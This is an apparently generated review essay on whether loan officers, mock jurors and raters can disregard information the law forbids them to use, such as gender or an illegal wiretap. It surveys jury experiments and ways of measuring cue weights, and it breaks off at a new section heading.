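# Do people stop using information the law forbids? Experiments and what they mean for human oversight of algorithmic decisions

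## Forbidden cues and how their use is measured

Anti-discrimination law and the law of evidence both forbid decision-makers from using certain information, even when it would help them judge a case correctly. A lender must not consider an applicant's sex, and a jury may have to disregard a confession that the police recorded without a warrant. Researchers in psychology, law, economics and computer science have tested whether people who already have such information obey the ban. The results also matter for automated decisions, because some laws, such as the EU AI Act, rely on human oversight, in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation and can change it. Engineers can delete gender from the data an algorithm receives, but the person reviewing its output may still know it.

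A loan officer who has handled personal loans for years may notice that women repay more reliably than men. In interviews for *Mindsets and Management* (2025), a study of gender and AI in online lending, staff at lending companies said the same, whatever the size of the loan. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a similar pattern in about 80,000 US personal loans from one online platform. At any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. The platform's algorithm did not use gender. When Coots and colleagues built their own gender-blind model from the same variables, it overestimated women's risk of default. Adding gender and race corrected the error and, by their estimate, would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points, but using them would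 have broken the law.

The officer works under the same law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the US rules on credit discrimination, revised them in April 2026 in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A creditor may consider any information it has obtained, as long as it does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis, such as sex. A statistical scoring system may include age, within limits, but no other prohibited basis. According to the official commentary, a lender who combines a score with individual discretion could still treat people differently on a prohibited basis. The officer who reads a first name on a form therefore has the information lawfully but must decide as if it were missing.

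A cue is information about a case that someone can use to judge it. Income and past defaults are permitted cues for the officer. Gender is a forbidden cue because a law or legal instruction bars it from influencing the decision, even if it predicts the outcome. Most forbidden cues are protected characteristics, which are traits such as gender, race or age that discrimination law covers, but other information, such as a recorded phone call, can also be a forbidden cue.

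### Why the law forbids a cue

Some forbidden cues are bad evidence. If a recording is so poor that nobody can make out the words, a judge may tell the jury to disregard it because it could mislead them. Other cues predict well, but the law forbids them because using them would be unfair or because someone broke the law to get them.

The classic American example of a predictive cue that the law forbids is sex, which an employer used to set pension contributions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978; text on Justia). Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the Department made them contribute 14.84% more than men. Neither side disputed the mortality figures. The Supreme Court still held that this was sex discrimination, because the Department would have treated each woman differently if she had been a man. Many women die earlier than the average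 man, and they had taken home less pay for a benefit they would never collect. The Court refused to order refunds, however. It accepted that conscientious pension administrators might well have thought the scheme lawful, or even have thought it unfair to charge men for women's longer lives, which shows how natural it can seem to use an accurate cue.

The law bans illegally obtained evidence for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) adapts an earlier mock-jury experiment in which an intercepted phone call contains a confession to a double killing. The judge tells some jurors to ignore the call because the recording is unreliable, and others because the police had no warrant.

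A ban on a predictive cue is a harder test of obedience because obeying it conflicts with the decision-maker's wish to be right. Someone who cares only about accuracy will disregard an unintelligible recording even without the judge's instruction, so if jurors ignore it, an experimenter cannot tell whether they followed the instruction or merely agreed with it. But a loan officer who stops using gender when it predicts repayment has to approve some loans and refuse others against their own best guess.

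How much accuracy a loan officer loses by ignoring a forbidden cue depends on the cue, and the officer may well overestimate the loss. Coots and colleagues measured how often their models gave a borrower who defaulted a higher risk than one who repaid. The model without gender and race did so 66.5% of the time, and the model with them 66.7%. Including gender corrected a consistent error about women as a group but barely helped to sort one borrower from another.

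Many people also stop seeing the use of a protected characteristic as unfair once they believe that it works. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2020) cites a survey by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues of 100 online workers about predictions for bail decisions. The share who thought it fair to use gender rose from 26% to 55% when the question added that gender would make the prediction more accurate. For race, the share rose from 21% to 42%. The sample was small and the question hypothetical, but a ban is likely to meet some resistance if half the people bound by it consider it pointless. The law also varies by setting. Loan officers can be forbidden to use gender, but in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a sentencing risk tool that took account of it, on the ground that this served accuracy. The court left open whether the practice violated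 the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Legal systems also differ in what they let the decision-maker know. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, by Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, compares laws that let lenders collect and use data on gender, laws that let them collect it but not use it in the lending model, and laws that prohibit collecting it. A ban on collection is a form of blinding, which means removing a forbidden cue from what a person or an algorithm sees. Where blinding works, the decision-maker doesn't have to ignore the cue. It often works badly for people because they can infer the cue from other information. The platform in the Coots study did not ask for gender but could estimate it from first names, and a loan officer can do the same at a glance.

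### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It requires no hostility. The Los Angeles pension managers were applying a mortality table, and a loan officer who favours women because they are more likely to repay is discriminating directly against men. Economists call this kind of treatment statistical discrimination. Charpentier (2022) explains in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* that some have defended it as an efficient response to limited information.

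Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, arises when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot justify the rule. According to Coots and colleagues, US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification in lending. An algorithm that is not given gender but still charges women more than their actual risk warrants could be indirectly discriminatory.

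In the United States, federal credit regulation no longer covers both forms, because the CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact with effect from 21 July. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a commentary that welcomes the change, notes that such claims survive for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unchanged. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Two organisations sued on 29 October to restore the older credit protections, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A woman whom a gender-blind model overcharges for an unsecured personal loan may therefore have no federal claim. The ban on direct use of her gender, which most of the experiments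 test, still stands.

The two forms overlap when a decision relies on a proxy, a permitted cue that carries information about a forbidden one, as a postcode can about race. Proxies can be hard to foresee. Charpentier recounts how someone searched anonymised records of New York taxi trips, which had no field for religion, for drivers who were inactive at Muslim prayer times, and soon found four. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), credit models met every formal fairness condition tested, but ordinary financial features affected predictions differently for men and women, a sign that those features carried information about gender. Under the CFPB's rule, a proxy is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour a group. That intention is hard for outsiders to prove, especially when the proxy is part of an officer's general impression of an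 applicant.

### Measuring how much a cue counts

Past decisions are a poor guide to whether the officer uses gender. If the officer approves 60% of women and 50% of men, the women may have had better finances. Analysts usually adjust for income, debts and so on, but Coots and colleagues point out that this can overstate or understate the officer's use of gender unless the analyst has all the information that went into the decision. Averages can also hide the source of a gap. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate strangers' scores on a maths test from their age, gender and education. Participants rated women lower on average, although women did better. They did not rate a woman below a man of the same age and education. The gap seemed to come mainly from a misunderstanding of how education and age relate to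 maths scores for each gender.

An experiment avoids this problem. The researcher prepares a set of loan files and randomly labels each applicant as a woman or a man, leaving income, debts and everything else unchanged. Gender then has no connection with the applicant's finances, so a consistent difference in approvals can only come from gender. Researchers usually vary gender across different files or show the two versions of a file to different participants, because an officer who saw the same file twice with only the name changed would guess the purpose.

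The quantity of interest is the cue weight: how much a decision changes when one cue changes and everything else stays the same. Gillis and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta(x) = d(x,1) - d(x,0),$$

where *d* is the decision, *x* is the rest of the file, and 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. Averaging over many files gives a single figure. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, researchers often estimate the weight with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of approval:

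$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k + w\,g.$$

Here *p* is the probability of approval, the *x* terms are the permitted cues, the *b* terms are their weights, *g* is 1 if the file describes a woman and 0 if it describes a man, and *w* is the cue weight of gender. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

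In an invented example, the officer's decisions give *w* = 1.0 before anyone mentions a ban. An application that would have a 50% chance of approval from a man has log-odds of 1.0 from a woman, which is a 73% chance. The lender then tells the officer not to use gender. In the next batch of files, *w* is 0.4 and the woman's chance is 60%. The cue weight that remains after the ban, here 0.4 or 40% of the original, is the residual reliance.

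| | Cue weight | A 50% case becomes | A 90% case becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1.0 | 73% | 96% |
| After the ban | 0.4 | 60% | 93% |

The last column shows why researchers prefer log-odds to percentage points. The same cue weight changes the chance of approval by 23 points for a borderline application but only 6 for a strong one, which is already likely to be approved. A study that used mostly easy cases could report a small gap in approvals and miss a large cue weight.

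The 40% figure can be wrong for several reasons, most commonly too little data. If the officer decides 1,000 files after the ban, all borderline and half of them women's, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.65. With 100 files it runs from about −0.4 to 1.2, which includes both perfect obedience and no obedience. So a study with 100 files that finds no significant effect of gender after a ban has not shown that the ban worked.

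A ban may also make the officer more erratic in general, which would shrink every weight in the regression, including the weight on income. If the weight on income also fell to 40% of its old value, gender would count for as much as before relative to income. It therefore helps to report how the weights on the permitted cues changed. A comparison group that judges the same files without a ban is useful too, because people's decisions drift with practice and fatigue.

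The average can also hide large differences between officers. Suppose that six officers in ten stop using gender and four use it as much as before. Women with borderline applications would then have an average approval rate of about 59%, almost the same as if all ten had cut their use by 60%. Retraining everyone would make sense only in the second case.

Finally, the weight on gender doesn't measure the use of proxies. An officer who stops using gender might start to count part-time work for or against applicants, and the regression would show no weight on gender. To detect this, a researcher has to vary likely proxies as well. A full audit of a person working with an algorithm also has to vary the algorithm's recommendation.

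### Why reliance might remain

If the 0.4 is real, one explanation is that people cannot ignore what they know, because by the time they are told to disregard the information, it has already changed how they read the rest of the file. This was long the usual reading of jury research. A short report in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described Northwestern political scientist Jonathan Casper's study of lawsuits against the police over illegal searches. Jurors awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when they knew that the search had turned up wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the result. A judge's order to disregard the outcome did not prevent the gap, and the report concluded that jurors were usually unable to obey.

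Those figures are equally consistent with jurors who could have ignored the outcome but chose not to. Jurors who think that officers who caught a wrongdoer do not deserve punishment would deliberately produce the same gap. Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue that much of the evidence that people cannot ignore information actually shows that they are unwilling to. If they are right, giving people a convincing reason for the ban should reduce residual reliance, and most of that reliance should come from people who say beforehand that they would use the cue. If people cannot ignore a cue, neither should be the case, and only blinding will help.

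A third possibility is that people do not notice that they use the cue. The loan officer may believe that gender no longer affects the decision and point to an applicant's "steadiness", a judgement that gender has already influenced. Research on algorithms offers some support for this. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of a pretrial risk score, cites earlier experiments which found that people tend to underestimate how far algorithmic advice changes their behaviour. Advice is not a forbidden cue, so extending this finding to gender is an assumption. An experimenter can check it by asking participants how much the cue influenced them and comparing their answers with their cue weights. An officer who sincerely reports no influence but has a weight of 0.4 will not respond to a better argument for the ban, because the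 officer sees nothing to stop doing. Showing the officer the weight might work better.

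## Jurors and raters told to disregard what they know

The oldest experiments on forbidden cues use mock jurors, usually college students or online volunteers, who read, watch or listen to a fictional trial and then vote on the verdict. They learn something that the law excludes, such as a past conviction or an illegally recorded phone call, and the judge tells them to disregard it. American courts presume that real juries obey such instructions, but few lawyers believe it. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson called the idea "unmitigated fiction" in 1949, and most psychologists came to agree. The law professor David Sklansky reviewed the experiments in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) and argued that they do not justify this much pessimism.

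### What the jury experiments found

Sklansky listed 33 published studies with very mixed results. In experiments at the London School of Economics, Cornish and Sealy (1973) found that a past conviction made mock jurors more likely to convict only if the earlier offence was similar, and that an instruction to disregard it removed the effect. Doob and Kirshenbaum (1972) found that an instruction limiting the use of a past conviction had no effect. In the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, jurors awarded higher damages after a judge told them to ignore the defendant's insurance. Researchers rarely repeated one another's designs exactly, and studies with the same design generally had different results.

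Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and the judge's instruction to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. Sklansky quotes them describing the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". For evidence that favoured the prosecution, less of the effect remained when the judge explained that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said it was illegally obtained. A general reminder at the end of the trial also helped. Evidence admitted over a lawyer's objection had a significant effect on verdicts because the dispute made it stand out. According to *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, a paper on courtroom objections,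 an objection can make testimony seem more important by showing jurors that the lawyer is worried about it.

Jurors showed some residual reliance, in the previous section's sense, but not much on average. That average is a rough guide at best, because it mixes evidence that would have decided a case with evidence that jurors would have given little weight anyway.

Sklansky thinks it also understates how well jurors obey. Some experimenters compared jurors who heard both the evidence and the instruction only with jurors who heard neither. This comparison can show whether an instruction works perfectly, but showing whether it works at all requires a third group that hears the evidence without the instruction. Suppose 40% of jurors convict without hearing a confession, 80% convict after hearing it, and 50% convict after hearing it and being told to ignore it. A researcher without the 80% group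 would report that the instruction had failed, although it had removed three quarters of the confession's effect.

Other experimenters used instructions that could hardly have worked. Greene and Dodge (1995) told jurors in a bank robbery case to use an earlier conviction only to help determine who the robber was. A juror could follow that instruction exactly and still reason that someone who had robbed before had probably done it again.

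Most of the mock jurors also voted alone. Jurors who deliberate seem to follow instructions better, perhaps because they have to give their reasons aloud and can remind each other what to leave out. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared wholly effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who did not. This is more reassuring for juries than for lending, because a loan officer who decides alone is more like the jurors who did not deliberate.

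Sklansky also suspects that researchers who expect disobedience are more likely to publish evidence of it. This is hard to prove, but later authors did misreport the London result, and some wrote that the instruction had no effect.

### Unreliable evidence and illegal evidence

Kassin and Sommers (1997) ran the original version of the intercepted confession experiment. Jurors mostly ignored the confession when the judge said the recording was unreliable, but did so less consistently when the judge said it was illegal.

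This is hard to reconcile with one popular account of why people cannot ignore what they know. In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors fit the evidence into a single narrative, and each item affects how they understand the others. To drop an item later, they would have to rebuild the whole story. Sklansky replies that jurors rebuild their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, and can presumably do it again when a judge rules something out. The jurors who heard that the recording was unreliable apparently did rebuild theirs. But they had no reason to want to keep the recording, so their verdicts show only that people can undo the effect of information they no longer trust.

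Other experiments on Sklansky's list suggest that jurors choose when to obey. Thompson and colleagues (1981) found that jurors followed an instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence from the prosecution but not from the defence. If jurors were unable to ignore information, it should not matter which side the information helped. But a juror who is reluctant to convict an innocent person has a good motive to keep evidence that points to innocence. Rind and colleagues (1995) found that jurors disregarded wiretap evidence only if the charge was serious.

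Explaining why evidence is excluded does not always help, however. In Pickel (1995), jurors told to disregard a past conviction did so only when the judge did not explain the legal basis for excluding it. Jurors told to disregard hearsay did so with or without an explanation.

### Whether people want to ignore the information

Dietvorst and Simonsohn tested whether people use such information on purpose. Their first study revisited Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it. Fischhoff gave people the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and they overestimated how many others would choose it. Psychologists took this as a failure to ignore the answer. Dietvorst and Simonsohn used a question about a historical conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked participants how knowing the answer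 would affect their predictions of what other people would say. According to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019), 73% said it would make them more accurate. This is reasonable, because some people will know the answer, so it is likely to be more popular than if everyone guessed.

The second study did the same for the curse of knowledge, the difficulty that informed people have in predicting what uninformed people think. In the original experiment, Camerer and colleagues (1989) told students what various companies had earned and asked them for judgements that depended on the forecasts of people who had not seen the earnings. They assumed that the students knew they should ignore the extra information. Dietvorst and Simonsohn described two fictional people, one of whom knew more about a company than the other, and asked participants how well each would do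 at this kind of task. About 70% expected the better-informed person to be more accurate, so the students in the original experiment were probably not trying to ignore what they knew.

In the third study, participants predicted how another person would answer a multiple-choice question. Dietvorst and Simonsohn first asked them whether they would use the correct answer if they had it. The researchers then gave the answer to some participants, chosen at random. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

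This is the most direct evidence that people can ignore information when they intend to, but the study randomised only who learned the answer, not who wanted to use it. People who say they would use an answer may differ from the rest in other ways. Some may know from experience that they are bad at ignoring things, in which case their "yes" would be a prediction about themselves rather than a choice. Nobody had forbidden the participants to use the answer, so we also cannot tell from the study how many would have obeyed a ban.

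The fourth study, with 571 participants, did include a ban. Dietvorst and Simonsohn replicated Kassin and Sommers's result that more jurors voted guilty when the judge excluded the confession because the police had no warrant than when the judge called it unreliable. Jurors' wish to use the confession statistically accounted for the difference. Dietvorst and Simonsohn then had the judge explain what would happen if courts allowed searches without a warrant. Guilty votes fell, and according to Chicago Booth Review, jurors were more likely to disregard the confession when the explanation was more detailed.

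This is better evidence than the third study because the experiment randomly assigned jurors to hear the explanation or not. An explanation of warrants probably wouldn't make anyone better at forgetting a confession, so at least some of the jurors who had been using it must have been doing so by choice. The explanation persuaded many jurors to ignore the confession, but it did not eliminate the confession's effect. The experiment does not establish whether the remaining jurors were unpersuaded or were trying to ignore the confession and failing.

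### A past conviction and a wiretap

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, compared several remedies. Their 1,432 US participants listened to about five minutes of evidence in the case against Jason Wells, a fictional employee accused of stealing $5,200 from a company safe. The researchers balanced the evidence, with six pieces pointing to guilt and six to innocence, so that any extra information could tip the verdict. In some conditions, a coworker or a police officer revealed that Wells had a criminal record. In others, participants learned of an unauthorised wiretap in which Wells admitted the theft. A second version of the case added an arson charge.

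Where participants heard a remedy, the defence lawyer protested and the judge agreed that the evidence should not have come in. The judge then did one of four things:

- told them that the evidence was inadmissible and that they must disregard it;
- told them that disregarding information is difficult and asked them, for the sake of a fair trial, to make an effort not to let it bias them (the call to neutralise);
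- gave a normative reason. For the wiretap, this was that the recording of a private conversation without a warrant had violated the defendant's rights under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution;
- offered $0.50 for reaching the same verdict as the majority of participants who had never heard the evidence.

The guilty rates below are converted from the odds ratios that Engel and colleagues published. They report 16 conditions but describe 17.

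| Inadmissible evidence | No instruction | Told to disregard | Call to neutralise | Normative reason | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft** | | | | | |
| None | 56% | | | | |
| Coworker: convicted of an attempted break-in | 53% | 45% | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| Coworker: thefts at work since Wells joined | 47% | | | | |
| Coworker: the same, and convicted of one of them | 61% | | | | |
| Police: three earlier property convictions | 50% | | | | |
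| Police: the same, and convicted of a theft at work | 56% | | | | |
| Wiretapped admission | 94% | 82% | 75% | 83% | 75% |
| **Theft and arson** | | | | | |
| None | 53% | | | | |
| Wiretapped admission | 95% | | | | |

None of the five versions of the criminal record had a significant effect. This surprised the researchers, who had planned to study only remedies for the bias such evidence causes and kept strengthening the evidence in the hope of finding one. With around 80 people in each condition, they could have missed a moderate effect of any single version. For a conviction for theft at the same company, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of a guilty verdict to more than a doubling. But the estimated odds rose with some versions and fell with others, which makes a large effect unlikely, at least in this case.

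The wiretap, by contrast, raised the guilty rate from 56% to 94%. All four remedies reduced it significantly but left it significantly above 56%. On the log-odds scale from the previous section, the cue weight of the wiretap was about 2.5 without an instruction and 1.3 after the plain instruction, so about half remained. The normative reason did no better. After the call to neutralise or the offer of money, about a third remained. The plain instruction seems less effective in percentage points, removing only 12 of the 38 points that the wiretap had added, because percentages close to 100% move little even when the cue weight changes a lot.

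These figures don't support a ranking of the remedies. Each of the four wiretap conditions with a remedy had about 88 participants, so a difference between 75% and 82% could easily be due to chance.

The normative reason in Engel's experiment differed from the one in Dietvorst and Simonsohn, which may be why the results seem to conflict. The judge in Dietvorst and Simonsohn's mock trial explained what would follow if the police could search without a warrant. Engel's judge said that the wiretap had violated the defendant's rights, which is closer to the "illegal" reason that persuaded fewer jurors in Kassin and Sommers. A juror who wants to convict a thief may accept that the police broke the law and still see no reason why the thief should benefit. Engel's experiment counts against the idea that a judge need only mention a legal reason for jurors to disregard evidence, but it leaves open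 whether a fuller argument would have worked better.

The $0.50 bonus is also a weaker test than it appears. It should have motivated people who could ignore the wiretap but saw no point in doing so, and 75% of those offered it still voted guilty. But participants who never heard the wiretap also voted guilty, by 56% to 44%, so a guilty verdict earned the bonus. Participants did not know this, but someone who wanted the money, ignored the wiretap completely and judged the rest of the evidence to be slightly against Wells would have voted to convict. So would someone who failed to ignore the wiretap.

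### A package of remedies

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to find a combination of remedies that works. Their jurors read about a shooting in a bar fight. The defendant claimed self-defence and had an old conviction that the jury should not have heard about. The study had four possible additions to the judge's instruction. The defence lawyer could question why the prosecution had brought up the conviction. The judge could explain that old convictions are less relevant than new ones. The jurors could commit at the start to disregarding inadmissible evidence, or write advice to help future jurors disregard it.

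In the first experiment, with 322 people, none of the additions had a significant effect by itself. Guilty votes were, if anything, slightly more common after the judge's explanation. Only all four additions together had a significant effect, raising the share of not-guilty votes from 48% to 60%. But Sandberg and colleagues tested 15 effects, and with that many tests, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck is slightly better than even.

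A second experiment had 624 new participants. Of those who never heard of the conviction, 43.5% voted guilty. The rate was 44.7% among those who heard of it without an objection, 46.5% among those who were told to disregard it, and 37.2% among those given the full package. The difference between the last two groups was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and the four groups overall did not differ significantly.

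As in Engel's experiment, the old conviction barely affected the verdict, so the instruction had almost nothing to remove. This is better described as a case in which no instruction was necessary than as another failure of judges' instructions, which is how Sandberg and colleagues count it. The package also did more than help people ignore the conviction, because the guilty rate fell below the level of around 43.5% expected if that were its only effect. Perhaps it fell further because the package included an argument for acquittal, in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had used an old conviction because its case was weak. To find out, the researchers would have had to give the argument about a weak case to jurors who had heard nothing inadmissible.

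Engel's results hint at the same problem. When the coworker mentioned the attempted break-in and the judge asked participants to neutralise its influence, 40% voted guilty, compared with 56% of those who never heard about it. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If it is real, people may overcorrect when they try to remove a bias they never had. A loan officer warned not to favour women, for example, could mark them down.

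### Whether a ban can backfire

The "pink elephant" in the title of Engel's paper refers to the idea that an instruction to ignore something makes people think about it more. Lawyers have long used a similar image, and Judge Jerome Frank attributed it to a Mark Twain story about a boy who had to stand in a corner and not think of a white elephant. Sklansky could find no such story. The likely source is Leo Tolstoy's anecdote about a childhood game, in which the animal was a white bear.

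According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, people trying to suppress a thought have to keep checking whether they are thinking it. When their attention is under strain, the checking continues and makes the thought more prominent. Jurors trying to follow complicated testimony and long legal instructions may well be under that kind of strain. Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a heavier mental load responded more strongly to inadmissible evidence.

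Reactance is a different, motivational explanation. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom try to win it back. Jurors firmly ordered to disregard testimony may therefore value it more. In an experiment by Wolf and Montgomery (1977), jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony when the judge merely ruled it out, but not when the judge also admonished them to disregard it. However, the judge's reason was that the officer had been on a stakeout that supposedly "did not legally extend" to what the officer saw the defendant do. Jurors may have reacted against this absurd reason as much as against the order.

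Both theories predict that a plain instruction will make matters worse. Several studies on Sklansky's list found this, but Engel's did not. The plain instruction reduced guilty votes after the wiretap, although at 94% they had little room to rise. They did not rise with the criminal record either, where there was plenty of room. So it seems that a ban can backfire but usually doesn't.

Thought suppression may also matter less than the elephant suggests, because the law lets jurors think about inadmissible evidence as long as they don't count it. In Kerwin and Shaffer's experiment, an instruction changed the verdicts of jurors who deliberated but not their beliefs about the defendant, so they could think the defendant guilty and still vote to acquit. Similarly, a loan officer can believe that women repay more reliably and still apply the same cut-off to everyone. This is probably harder for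 people who estimate risks, since an estimate is a statement of what they believe.

### Raters asked not to favour a group

A mock juror usually gives one verdict, whereas people who sort applications make many decisions and can make different kinds of mistakes. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination* (2019), distinguish two sources of unequal treatment. Noise is the number of errors a rater makes, whoever they affect, and bias is the degree to which the errors favour one group. They measure both with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell two categories apart. In its terms, noise is a poor ability to tell good applicants from bad ones (low sensitivity), and bias is a difference in the threshold (criterion) that a rater applies to each group.

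Axt and Lai give the example of a company that has to fill 50 internships from 50 men and 50 women, where half of each group is well qualified. The company judges 60% of applicants correctly, so it makes 20 errors about men and 20 about women. It hires 15 unqualified men and rejects 5 qualified ones, while for women these numbers are reversed. As a result, it hires 35 men and 15 women. (Axt and Lai put the men's share at 60%, but these figures give 70%.) The company can reduce the gap to 27 men and 23 women in two ways. It can become 92% accurate, even if its remaining errors are as lopsided as before. Or it can stay at 60% accuracy but spread its errors almost evenly, so that 55% of those about men and 45% of those about women are in the applicant's favour.

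In eight studies with 7,921 participants, Axt and Lai tested which measures affect bias and which affect noise. Changing how much time people had, or how motivated they were to study the relevant information, changed the noise but not the bias. Asking people not to favour a particular group reduced bias but not noise, and also requiring them to take longer reduced both. Blinding, which removed the group information, eliminated the bias and also reduced the noise, probably because raters had one less thing to distract them.

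These results are encouraging, because a simple request made a difference. They also suggest that advice to slow down and be careful will not stop someone from using a forbidden cue. A careful loan officer who favours women will make fewer mistakes but still favour women. The request probably also has to name the cue. Axt and Lai describe earlier work by Axt and Nosek (2018) in which a warning about physical attractiveness reduced favouritism towards attractive people, but a warning that people would differ on "irrelevant characteristics" did not.

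However, the test was easy, because raters who ignore an irrelevant cue become no less accurate and may become more so. Axt and Lai describe the demographic information in such tasks as irrelevant, and in their example gender is unrelated to who is qualified. The loan officer in the previous section would be giving up a cue that does predict repayment, just as Engel's jurors gave up informative evidence when they set aside a confession.

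### Cannot or will not

People can sometimes disregard what they know, at least partly. In Engel's experiment, a plain order from the judge cut the weight jurors gave a confession by about half. In other experiments, jurors obeyed more when they had a reason they accepted, and obeyed selectively when obedience would have hurt the defendant. None of this should happen if information automatically affects everyone who hears it.

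The claim that people can ignore information whenever they want to also goes further than the evidence. If it were true, a good enough reason would bring verdicts back to where they would have been without the information. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's explanation reduced guilty votes but did not persuade every juror, and none of the four remedies in Engel's experiment brought verdicts back to that point. The most telling of the four was the call to neutralise, in which the judge appealed to fairness, warned that the task was difficult and asked for effort, yet 75% still voted guilty. Either many people were unmoved by the appeal to fairness, or they were moved but could not do what the judge asked.

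A single verdict from each person cannot separate these possibilities. Of every 100 people in Engel's theft case, the wiretap turned about 38 from not guilty to guilty, and the call to neutralise turned about half of those back. Perhaps half of the people it had swayed ignored the wiretap completely and the rest did not try. Or all of them may have discounted it partly, which changed the votes only of those who were already close to changing their minds. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's third study makes the first reading more plausible, because the bias there was confined to people who had said they would use the information. An experimenter could check by asking Engel's jurors, before they heard the wiretap, whether they would use it. If those who promised to ignore it voted guilty more often than people who never heard it, that would be good evidence that they were unable to ignore it.

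Some people may not take in the ban. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024) found that a judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. Asked to summarise the judge's instructions in their own words, only 6.5% of participants mentioned the one about misinformation, and 25% did not remember receiving it when asked directly. The study did not test instructions about inadmissible evidence, but people could also miss any other ban that is one paragraph among many. Researchers who do not check for this may wrongly conclude that people defied a ban they had not taken in.

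*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that even judges, whose job includes ruling on what juries may hear, often failed to disregard inadmissible information, although they succeeded in some situations. Training and experience evidently do not guarantee that people can ignore what they know. Loan officers have a further handicap, because they may have learned from years of loans what gender predicts, whereas a juror hears about a confession once, from someone else.

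## Cues learned from feedback and then ruled out

A loan officer who approves a loan later finds out whether the borrower repaid. Mock jurors get no such feedback, and the participants in Engel and colleagues' study never found out whether their verdict was right. To test a ban on a cue people have learned from feedback, an experimenter has to teach them the cue first and then forbid it.

No published experiment seems to have taught people to use a cue through feedback and then imposed a legal ban on using it. Psychologists have come close by telling people that a cue they had learned to use no longer mattered, and economists have studied what people do when following a rule costs them money.

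### Teaching a cue and then forbidding it

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. The researcher writes artificial loan files, each with an income, a debt level and a gender, and uses a formula to decide which borrowers repay. Gender is unrelated to income and debt, but women repay more often than men with the same finances. In a training phase, participants judge the files one at a time and see after each whether the borrower repaid. This outcome feedback teaches them that gender helps predict repayment. The researcher then tells them that the law forbids using gender, and they judge a second batch.

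Besides the usual comparison group that never hears of a ban, the researcher needs a group that hears of it before the first file.

| Group | First 40 files, with outcome feedback | Next 40 files |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | Gender allowed | Gender allowed |
| Late ban | Gender allowed | Gender forbidden |
| Early ban | Gender forbidden | Gender forbidden |

Half of each group would go on receiving outcome feedback during the second batch, and the other half would not.

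Suppose the half without feedback ends with a cue weight of 1.0 if there was no ban, 0.4 after the late ban and 0.1 after the early ban. The late ban has then removed 60% of the weight, and the 0.3 difference between the banned groups comes from having used the cue before it was forbidden. If both banned groups ended at 0.4, the timing of the ban would make no difference, perhaps because some participants reject the ban or because the early group learned the cue from the feedback anyway. In the half that keeps its feedback, the researcher would check whether the weight starts low after the late ban and then rises again, because a loan officer's daily experience might undo a ban in the same way.

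With 100 people in each group and no feedback for anyone in the second batch, each group would make 4,000 decisions after the ban. If all the files were borderline, that would be enough to estimate the weight to within about 0.12 either way. The margin would be wider in practice because participants differ from one another, but a gap as large as 0.3 should still be visible.

Participants also have prior beliefs about gender and money. Researchers can separate the effects of these beliefs from those of the training by making women the better payers for half of the participants and men for the other half. Researchers also need to check that participants learned the cue, since someone who never noticed that gender mattered will seem to obey the ban perfectly.

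### Instructions that contradict experience

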